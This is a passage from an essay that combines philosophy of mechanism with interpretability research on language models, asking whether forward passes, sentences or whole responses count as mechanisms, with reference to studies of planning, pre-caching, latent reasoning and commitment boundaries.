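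If someone pastes the whole line up to the last equals sign into the place where the model's reply would go, the network processes everything in one pass. It then gives probabilities for the next token, and 408 is presumably the most likely. Because of the mask, the activations at "17 × 20 =" are the same ones that pass 5 computed (apart from rounding), and they feed into the same later positions. One pass has replaced seventeen without changing the dependencies among the activations.

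In the pasted version, the network's outputs no longer determine the tokens. In the original run, the sampler chose 340 using the top layer's output at pass 5, whereas in the pasted version 340 would be there whatever the network computed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent generation as one large circuit made of copies of the network, in which the outputs of earlier copies feed the inputs of later ones. Pasting the text in removes those connections and leaves the rest intact. The causal difference between reading a text and writing it therefore lies in the token choices, and the number of passes is a poor guide to it.

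Generating text doesn't require one full pass per token either. In speculative decoding, a lightweight drafting program proposes several tokens and the main network checks them all in one pass. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in version called multi-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues describe small extra modules of one layer each that draft candidate tokens, which the model then verifies in parallel.

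Here is how this could go in the arithmetic line under greedy decoding:

1. The text so far ends in 340, and the drafter proposes the five tokens ", 17 × 4 =".
2. The main network runs once over 340 and the five drafted tokens, which gives its probabilities after each of them.
3. The system compares each drafted token with the main network's most probable token at that point. All five match, so it keeps them.
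4. The same pass has also produced probabilities for what follows the last drafted token, so the system adds 68.

One pass has replaced passes 6 to 11 without changing the text. If the drafter had proposed ", 17 × 5 =", the system would have kept the first three tokens, replaced 5 with 4 and discarded the rest. Some of the pass's computation would then have been on a continuation that never became part of the text.

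The match does not hold at all for text diffusion models. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, works on a whole block of tokens at once, and both provisional tokens and vectors carry over from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the longest chain of computation between points that a person could read. This chain is 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding autoregressive Gemma model if the provisional material counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if it counts as readable.

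If each pass were a mechanism, switching on speculative decoding could reduce the number of mechanisms behind a reply without changing a word of it. That seems like a good reason not to treat each pass as a separate mechanism. Token choices are a more stable unit, because speculative decoding doesn't change them, even when several depend on the same pass.

### When a vector goes back instead of a token

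In latent chain of thought, a model reasons by feeding back vectors, which carry more information than tokens. Coconut, a method from Meta, skips the sampler for a fixed number of steps and uses the network's final vector as the next input. CODI also reasons in vectors, but its training moves the model's internal states closer to those of a teacher model that writes out its reasoning.

In a model as wide as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the returning vector would take up 16,384 bytes, the same size as the output each layer sends to the next. Six latent passes through 80 layers are therefore much like one pass through a 480-layer network that repeats the same 80 layers of weights six times. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count latent passes this way in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. For a model that reasons in text, they treat the longest unreadable chain in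 an entire reply as no longer than that of a single pass. For latent reasoning, they multiply the single-pass length by the number of latent steps.

So near-decomposability gives no reason to cut between two latent passes rather than between layers 40 and 41. But latent passes are harder to merge than ordinary ones. Each pass needs the vector produced by the one before it, so the network can't simply run the passes in parallel, as it can with a finished text. The prompt and the weights still determine the vectors, but recomputing them exactly requires going through the steps in order.

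Some designs carry over both tokens and internal vectors. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer samples a token as usual, then combines it with the previous top-layer vector before the next pass. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and often wrote shorter reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design that also feeds back outputs from inside the individual layers. These models write ordinary text, so a reader couldn't tell from a transcript that anything besides the tokens was fed back to the bottom layer.

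It is hard to know how far the two-route account applies to closed models. Sheffield and colleagues mention press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may run its layers in a loop before each token. They also mention a statement from OpenAI's chief scientist that the model is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. Such looping makes each pass deeper but doesn't by itself add a new route between positions.

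### What happens when one latent step goes missing

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether latent steps behave like stages of a calculation. They used Coconut and CODI versions of three models (GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3), each with six latent steps. In the basic experiment, they replaced the vector at one step with zeros, recomputed everything after it, and checked whether the final answer changed.

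On grade-school math problems, removing one step changed 10 to 20 percent or more of the answers in several of the models. On commonsense questions, the figure mostly stayed below 10 percent. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several cases removing a middle step had the biggest effect. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and stronger base models were less sensitive than weaker ones. Most answers stayed the same when any single step was removed. That could be because the remaining steps made up for the missing one, or because the missing step contributed little to begin with.

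They also stopped the process early and read off an answer after each step. On the commonsense questions, the share of correct answers that had appeared by each step rose quickly and leveled off within a few steps. On the math problems, it often kept rising up to the sixth step.

A third test used yes-or-no questions that the same model answered differently on different runs. Li and colleagues scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format and found one already well ahead at the early steps. But a separate probe on the latent vectors showed substantial support for both answers until a drop at the last step. So the model's output can lean toward one answer while its internal state still supports the other, and it would be a mistake to pick a single step as the moment the model decided.

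Zeros are an extreme replacement, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that using them may push the network into states it never normally enters. Craver and colleagues require interventions to stay within the normal range for the same reason. As a check, Li and colleagues compared six kinds of replacement on one of the CODI models, including average vectors and added noise, and found a similar pattern across steps. But they tested only six-step models and changed only one step at a time.

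The result most relevant to dividing up a process comes from Li and colleagues, who removed one step of latent reasoning and measured how much this shifted the answer probabilities at each later step. They did the same with models that reason in text, after splitting the written reasoning into up to six segments. In the text models, at least 60 percent of the measured influence was between neighboring segments, so the process looked like a chain. In the latent models, much more of the influence skipped over neighboring steps, and in Coconut it often went from an early step to the last one.

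Li and colleagues interpret this as influence that bypasses the steps in between. Such influence is possible because later positions can use the cached keys and values of any earlier position. But the experiment doesn't show that this happened. After removing step 1, they let steps 2 to 5 change as well, so the effect could have passed through all of those steps without changing the answer probabilities until step 6. Distinguishing the two explanations would require removing step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values.

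## Do early steps prepare for later ones?

At pass 6 of the arithmetic line, the network only has to make a comma likely after "17 × 20 = 340". Suppose the same pass also works out that 17 × 4 is 68, and pass 11 reads this result from the cache. The 68 doesn't help predict the comma. Someone who described only how pass 6 gets from its prefix to its probabilities would have to call that computation idle, even though it later led to the right number.

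If early passes often prepare for later ones, we can't describe what a pass does without mentioning later passes, so it would be a mistake to treat each pass as a self-contained run. Alternatively, each pass may do only what its own token requires, and later passes may reuse whatever happens to help them. The passes would still affect one another, but we could describe each one's role without referring to the others.

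### A rhyme before the line

The best-known evidence of preparation comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

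To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed both and strengthened a feature for "green", at one position at a time. This changed the probability of the last word only at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" and let the model write the line again, the wording changed to suit a new ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. One poem that opened with moonlight continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

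The "rabbit" features also influenced the middle of the line. They strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. The pass at the line break only had to produce "His", and it is hard to see how "rabbit" would help with that, so these features look like preparation for later words. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their tools missed some, or the model doesn't always settle on a rhyme that early.

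### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues traced these influences with attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for part of the network that uses 30 million features instead of the original neurons. They then worked backward from one output token to find which features had contributed to it, and which earlier features had contributed to those.

The substitute doesn't cover attention. A graph takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so it can show that information about "rabbit" moved from the line break to a later position, but not why the later position attended to the line break. This is a serious gap, because attention is the only way one pass's internal results reach another in an ordinary transformer. The graphs also contain "error nodes", which stand for activity that the substitute fails to reproduce and that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues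 found the graphs satisfyingly informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They treat the graphs as hypotheses, so their conclusions depend mostly on interventions in the real model.

Each graph also explains only one token. The graph for "rabbit" takes the earlier words of the line as part of its input, and Lindsey and colleagues needed a second graph to find out where "like" came from.

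### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two ways a pass could help later ones. In pre-caching, the pass computes something that may be irrelevant to its own token, for use later. With breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current token also happen to be the ones that help later.

It may seem odd that training would ever lead to pre-caching, since next-token prediction scores each prediction separately. But later predictions depend on earlier internal results, so an error at a later position can change how the network processes earlier ones. Let θᵢ be the weights as used at position i, and let ℓⱼ be the loss (a measure of prediction error) at position j. The total training signal is then

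∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i reward work at position i that helps predict the next token, and those with j > i reward work there that reduces errors at later positions. Even plain next-token training can therefore favor part of a pass for its effects on later passes. On Garson's view, a mechanism's function depends on what a selection process favored it for, so these effects could count toward that part's function.

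Myopic training deletes the terms with j > i. A myopic network can still read earlier results through attention, but training never adjusts those results to make them more useful later. If a myopic network predicts as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss between the two networks the myopia gap.

The first experiment used a task that should require pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if the switch is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. The ordinary networks did this and reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives 1.26.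 The ordinary network still computed the sines in a version where the switch was on only 1 percent of the time, so that each sine had about a 90 percent chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of never being needed.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks with the design of the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to multiply whole numbers without writing out partial products. Ordinary and myopic training both gave essentially perfect results on two-digit numbers, so a problem the size of 17 × 24 doesn't seem to need pre-caching. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary network was right 99 percent of the time and the myopic one 26 percent.

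Padding the numbers with zeros improved the ordinary network's results but hurt the myopic network, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent. Wu and colleagues propose that the ordinary network uses the extra positions for calculation. In the middle of the padding, the correct prediction is another zero, so the output there doesn't show what else the network is calculating.

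The effect was much smaller on ordinary language. A GPT-2 network had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94 percent of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone. Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size. These models had already had ordinary training before the comparison, so the gap may have grown partly because the larger ones had more to unlearn.

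### Features with no immediate use

A model may compute a feature that does nothing for the next token for reasons other than pre-caching. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that the same weights process every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions may also appear at others where it has no use. They call this circuit sharing. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it tracked squares with no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than squares that mattered. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to the tracking of these irrelevant squares.

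They also trained very small networks on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a far bigger gap than Wu and colleagues found with the larger GPT-2, so size can't be the only thing that determines how much pre-caching matters. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as accurate in the myopic networks as in the normally trained ones. Of the features they tracked, only the one for position in the story depended more on pre-caching.

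In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the researchers removed one feature at a time at a single position and compared the effect on the next-token prediction with the effect on later predictions. They counted a feature as pre-cached if it mostly affected later predictions. Many of the features at both extremes of this comparison related to program code or the formal structure of a text.

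Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple map to read upcoming tokens, up to five further ahead, from the network's internal state. If pre-cached features held predictions about those tokens, the map should have relied on them heavily. Instead, it tended to rely less on features whose effects fell more on later predictions. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The correlation is good evidence that reading a future word from a network's internal state isn't enough to show preparation. It is weaker evidence against preparation, because a feature can help later passes without pointing to any particular word. For example, a feature that records an open bracket in a program might matter only when the bracket has to be closed. The correlation also covers features in general, so a planned rhyme would hardly affect it.

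### Articles and rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A model's internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word and must shape the preceding words to fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose the right article, writing "an" because features for "accountant" were active, and it did so less often when they suppressed those features.

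This meets the standard for planning, but it isn't clearly pre-caching, because the "accountant" features help choose the very next token. We can describe the pass as selecting "an", even though the explanation involves a word that isn't in the text yet.

Couplets are a better test because the rhyme is several words away. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line. These features led the network to attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the rhyme sound. When the researchers substituted a different rhyme sound there, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while the best of them normally rhymed about 60 percent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did,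 so the models seem to look up the rhyme late in the line rather than plan the line around it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning a universal mechanism. They shifted the internal state at the end of a poem's first line toward another rhyme. In one case, this changed Gemma 2 9B's next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the wording led up to the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and asked the model to fill in the ending. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

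The strength of this evidence depends on where the intervention was made, though. Intervening at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in every model. But the state there presumably includes how the word sounds, so altering it is a bit like giving the model a different first line. Each later pass could then retrieve the new sound and compute afresh how to lead up to a rhyme with it. An effect at the line break is better evidence that an earlier pass had prepared something, and that effect was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

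*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separated these cases more clearly. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, where it worked up to 63 percent of the time. Around layer 30 of that model, influence over the rhyme moves from the first line's rhyming word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The other models, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, drew on the rhyming word instead of the information at the line break. The replacement test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the rest was large. In ordinary prose, attempts to read the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

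Some evidence comes from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. When applied to Opus 4.6, the method produced a description of a plan to end a couplet with "rabbit" before the model reached that word. As Ma and Rui's results show, a readout alone can't establish that later passes use the information.

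Results differ for problems that need step-by-step reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports tests on tasks such as parity, where the model has to count through a string of digits. The probability of the correct final answer, as read from the model's internal state, stayed flat until about one step before the reasoning ended. The early steps still helped, apparently by providing intermediate results rather than by settling the answer in advance.

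### Words put in a model's mouth

Later passes might use internal states from earlier passes even if nothing in those states was computed in preparation for them. Testing whether they do requires changing the cached states while keeping the text the same.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with prefilled replies, in which someone else writes part of the model's answer. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that, the models typically replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then added the internal pattern for "bread" at positions before the prefilled word. The text was identical, but the models were now more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason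 for it. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word didn't have a similar effect.

The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Since the text was the same with and without the injection, the difference in the answers must have come from the stored internal states. So at least some later passes use those states, rather than only inferring from the text what the model would have said.

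But this is reuse, which fits the breadcrumbs account well. A state that favors "bread" is immediately useful for choosing the next word. A later pass then uses that state to answer a question that was asked only after the state had formed.

Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated a related test on large open models, which had to report whether someone had injected a concept. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. This finding is less of a worry for the prefill experiment, because Lindsey also compared the matching concept with randomly chosen ones.

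### Where the steps form a unit

Rhyming couplets provide the best case for functional unity across steps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B, a full description of what happens at the line break has to mention a word that comes several steps later. Long multiplication is another good case, though the evidence comes from small networks trained specifically for it. For these tasks, treating each pass as a self-contained run leaves out some of what the pass does.

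The evidence that earlier passes prepare for later ones is much weaker for ordinary prose. In the models that researchers have compared, most of the benefit of earlier passes there comes from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current token that also help with later ones. The steps in step-by-step reasoning may well belong together, but the evidence for that has to come mainly from the effects of the written text. Even in poetry, the experiments support preparation only over the span of a line, and none of them shows that the first pass of a long reply prepares for the last.

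How much early passes prepare for later ones may depend on training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted. A model that wrongly favors "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" from the training text and can continue from there. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from its mistake, so this kind of training may do more to encourage early passes that prepare for later ones.

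## Is a whole response one mechanism with stages?

The case for treating a whole response as one mechanism starts from the phenomenon to be explained, for example that the model answered 408 when a user asked for 17 × 24. If the question led the system to write 340 and 68, and those numbers led to 408, then steps 5 and 11 count as components on Craver and colleagues' account, because they lie causally between input and output. Early passes don't have to prepare for later ones for this to hold.

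An analogy from interpretability research makes the same point. In the slides for a conference talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) write that chain of thought is to a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, "as activations are to a forward pass". Researchers look at the activations in intermediate layers to explain how a pass turns a prefix into probabilities. They can similarly look at the sentences between a question and its answer to explain how a reasoning model gets from one to the other. Macar and colleagues suggest thinking of these sentences as replacements for intermediate activations.

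The analogy is imperfect. The slides list ways in which written reasoning is harder to study, such as that it is random and comes in discrete pieces. Written reasoning is also less complete, because the activations are everything that happens inside a pass, whereas each sentence is the product of many passes, each with its own activations. Sentences can still be stages of a mechanism, though each stage has a mechanism inside it.

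### Capacities that no single pass has

Theoretical computer science gives a further reason to look at the whole run. A pass goes through the same number of layers however long the input is, so theorists compare it to a circuit of fixed depth. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, transformers without chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of moderate size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. With chain of thought, an idealized transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more specifically that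 T steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use such results to derive limits on existing models. In one of their tasks, the model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 possible rearrangements, and must give their combined effect. If TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹ that contains it, which most theorists believe but nobody had proved by September 2026, then on long enough lists any transformer that answers after a fixed number of passes will do almost no better than guessing, which succeeds one time in sixty. A model that writes down the running result after each rearrangement can solve lists of any length, so the whole run has a capacity that no single pass has.

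He and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. With a chain of thought, the models were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, roughly chance. Models that never wrote a chain handled short lists. Two-layer models broke down at 16 rearrangements, while eight-layer models still got 89 percent right at 64.

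The theory is about tasks whose size can grow, and a model may be able to complete a short task such as 17 × 24 in one forward pass. The results also concern what transformers can express, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that they don't directly show that a model can learn to use the extra steps well.

On harder mathematics, open reasoning models do seem to depend on the text of their chains of thought. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of four such models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition.

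### Which sentences matter

If the text as a whole lies between question and answer, we can then ask which parts of it affect the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses sentences as its unit of analysis. A single token means little on its own, and a paragraph can combine several steps of reasoning, but a sentence is usually coherent and often matches one step.

They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They picked ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The twenty responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, or expressing doubt and backtracking.

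Their main method was resampling, or regenerating the rest of a text many times from a chosen point. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They excluded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then measured how far the two sets of final answers differed. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt affected the answers most, while those containing calculations or recalled facts had less effect.

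An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked the calculating sentences as most important instead. The two rankings are compatible if a plan largely settles which calculations will follow. In one response, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first assumed that each hexadecimal digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. That is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. At sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and continuations from that point reached the right answer, 19, far more often. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this change, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

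A sentence can be part of the mechanism even if it has a low resampling score, which measures how much the outcome changes when the model regenerates that sentence. In the arithmetic line, nearly every rerun will put 340 after "17 × 20 =", so resampling will rarely produce an alternative that could change the final answer. But 340 may still be the number that pass 13 copies and pass 17 uses. Resampling does have an advantage over cruder edits, such as swapping in "banana", because the model itself writes the replacement sentences, which keeps them within the normal range that Craver and colleagues require.

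In the second method, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention from each sentence to each earlier one. They found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. Planning, doubting and checking sentences got the most attention from these heads. The sixteen most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for heads picked at random.

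Attention doesn't prove influence, so the researchers also switched heads off. With every head working, the model solved 64 percent of a separate set of problems. Disabling the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, reduced this to 28 percent, while disabling 512 mostly different heads in the same layers reduced it to 37 percent. The 9-point difference is real, but small compared with the 27-point drop from disabling the second set.

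For the third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the token probabilities in each later sentence. Blocking is meant to measure the sentence's direct influence, whereas resampling captures every way it affects what follows. In the binary-digits response, blocking linked the decision to double-check the 20 (sentence 12) with the discovery that 19 and 20 conflict (sentence 43), and linked both with the sentences near the end where the model explained the conflict.

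The three methods agreed only modestly. The effects from blocking and from resampling had an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The average correlation between receiver-head attention and resampling was 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, because the two measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But with correlations this low, two methods would often produce different lists of the most important sentences. The finding about types of sentence is firmer, since planning and doubting sentences also stood out in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both under resampling and in the attention patterns. So there is good evidence that some sentences are working parts, but much weaker evidence about which ones they are.

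### When the answer settles

Bogdan and colleagues left out the last stretch of each response, where more than 98 percent of reruns already gave the same answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, examined where such stretches begin and whether they have any effect.

They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, added the marker that ends reasoning, and prompted the model for its final answer. They recorded the answer and used the probability of its first token as a measure of confidence. They did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, on problems in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. They kept only responses in which reasoning helped, and dropped those where the model got the answer right without reasoning.

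Confidence usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In 3,119 responses by gpt-oss-20b to MATH-500 problems, the biggest rise at a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the biggest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Before the boundary, models often gave another answer with fair confidence and later dropped it. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning.

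Sentences that open with words like "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the model is still working toward its answer.

Scalena and colleagues then trained a small probe to detect the boundary from the network's internal activity, which let them stop the reasoning there. The largest median reduction in reasoning tokens was 55 percent, for Gemma on MATH-500, although the probe fired too early in 16 percent of those responses and never fired in 25 percent. The median reduction for gpt-oss-20b was 35 percent. Its accuracy was lower when the probe was set to stop the reasoning more readily. One setting cut 26 percent of the tokens and kept 98 percent of the full accuracy, while the other cut 39 percent and kept 89 percent.

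### A mechanism can end before the text does

If the phenomenon is that the model arrived at a particular answer, the sentences after the commitment boundary aren't part of the mechanism, however many there are. They come after the output, just as pass 18 of the arithmetic line comes after 408. So the one-mechanism view is more plausible for the stretch from the question to the settled answer than for the whole response.

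Scalena and colleagues tested this by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems, changing each by up to five. When they corrupted 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary and asked for an answer at that point, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they kept the whole text and corrupted 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95 percent. When they corrupted 50 percent, the figures were 27 and 72 percent, respectively.

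Corrupting half the later numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs, so "epiphenomenal", which suggests no effects, is too strong a description of the later text. One likely reason for the change is that the model copies the answer from a restatement in the later text. An explanation of why the last line contains certain digits may therefore have to include that restatement, even though the model had settled on the answer long before.

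Whether checking belongs in the explanation also depends on what is being explained. A check that finds no mistake doesn't help explain how the model got its answer in that run. But if similar checks catch mistakes in other runs, they help explain why the model is usually right. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have roles their test can't detect, such as helping with follow-up questions.

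The outcome also became likely before the boundary. In the binary-digits response, sentence 13 made 19 the likely answer, but the model didn't work it out until about 25 sentences later. Forcing an answer seems mostly to detect when the answer has appeared in the text. He et al. gave Qwen3-32B the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of its own reasoning on AIME 2024 problems, and it got 13, 33 and 60 percent of them right. The answer already appeared in that part of the reasoning for 16, 38 and 68 percent of the problems. An explanation of the answer therefore has to start well before the boundary.

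If a question is easy enough, the boundary could come before the first word. Suppose a model gives 408 when made to answer 17 × 24 immediately. The whole line of arithmetic would then come after the boundary, and the mechanism for the answer might be a single pass. Confirming this would take further tests, because the direct route might only be a backup.

### What if every run is different?

The minimal definition of a mechanism allows for chance and for one-off mechanisms, like the series of accidents behind a particular shipwreck. So the fact that sampling can produce a different text each time the same question is asked doesn't rule out a mechanism.

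One-off mechanisms are usually hard to study because researchers cannot repeat an event, such as a shipwreck, with one detail changed. Generated text is much easier to study because researchers can restart a response from any sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did a hundred times, and test what would probably have happened if the model had written something else at that point.

The same type of mechanism may also recur across runs whose texts read differently. Scalena and colleagues took different responses by gpt-oss-20b to the same MATH-500 problem and compared the intermediate answers that the model held for a while and then dropped. The median overlap between two responses was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets, and the same answers tended to come up at similar points.

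Chance does limit what we can explain. If 340 had a probability of 0.99 and the sampler drew 350 anyway, nothing in the network explains why it drew 350. We can only give the probabilities and trace what followed from the draw.

### What if the analyst chooses the stages?

Both studies of reasoning divided the text into sentences because that was practical. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that a model may commit to an answer in the middle of a sentence. Dividing the text into clauses or paragraphs could have produced a different number of stages.

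If the analyst chose a finer division, there would be more stages and the commitment boundary would move by a few words, but the text after the boundary would still be outside the mechanism.

There is also some evidence that sentences are better units than arbitrary strings of tokens. He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of finished chains, and accuracy changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens instead lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, although 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. The information the model needs for its final answer evidently survives shuffling as long as sentences stay whole.

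But this test only concerns how a model reads a finished chain. The order of the sentences presumably mattered when the model was writing them, since it couldn't add two partial products before it had them. Units larger than a sentence can also be reasonable. Bogdan and colleagues group the sentences of the binary-digits response into chunks, such as setting up the conversion, carrying it out and checking it, much as the arithmetic line divides into three blocks.

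### What if one network does all the work?

A response could have several stages even though the same network, with the same weights, is active throughout. Different molecules are active at different stages of making a protein in a cell, but one carpenter can saw, plane and glue a table in three stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which activities come first and parts are distinct only through what they do. On this view, planning and calculating are different stages if the network does something different in each.

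There is a little evidence that it does. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's type from activity in the network's last layer, and it scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This evidence is weak because the words alone often indicate the type. A sentence that begins with "Wait" probably expresses doubt, and one full of equations is probably a calculation.

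The carpenter comparison works less well when all the steps are alike. In the rearrangement task, each step of the chain applies one more rearrangement to the previous result. This task provides the clearest evidence of a capacity that only the whole run has, yet someone could explain the run by describing one step and adding that the model repeats it until the list ends.

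## Is generation a repeated cycle, like a neuron firing again and again?

We can often explain a repeating process, such as a heartbeat, by describing one step and saying that it repeats. But repetition takes several forms, and the number of mechanisms involved depends on the form.

In independent repetition, every run starts from the same conditions, whatever happened in the run before. An example is asking a model for 17 × 24 in eighteen separate chats. In linked repetition, the end state of one run is part of the starting state of the next, as when a cashier adds each item to a running total. In a sustained rhythm, the repetition itself is the phenomenon. For example, someone might ask why people get sleepy about every 24 hours, rather than why they got sleepy on a particular night.

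The steps of generation aren't strictly independent, because each one lengthens the prefix. It is less clear how much an explanation loses if it describes one typical step and treats the others as repetitions of it.

### One spike or many

Neurons show how the same events can count as many runs or as one process. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, or spike, based on experiments with the giant nerve fiber of the squid. The main equation describes how the voltage V across the membrane changes over time:

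C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

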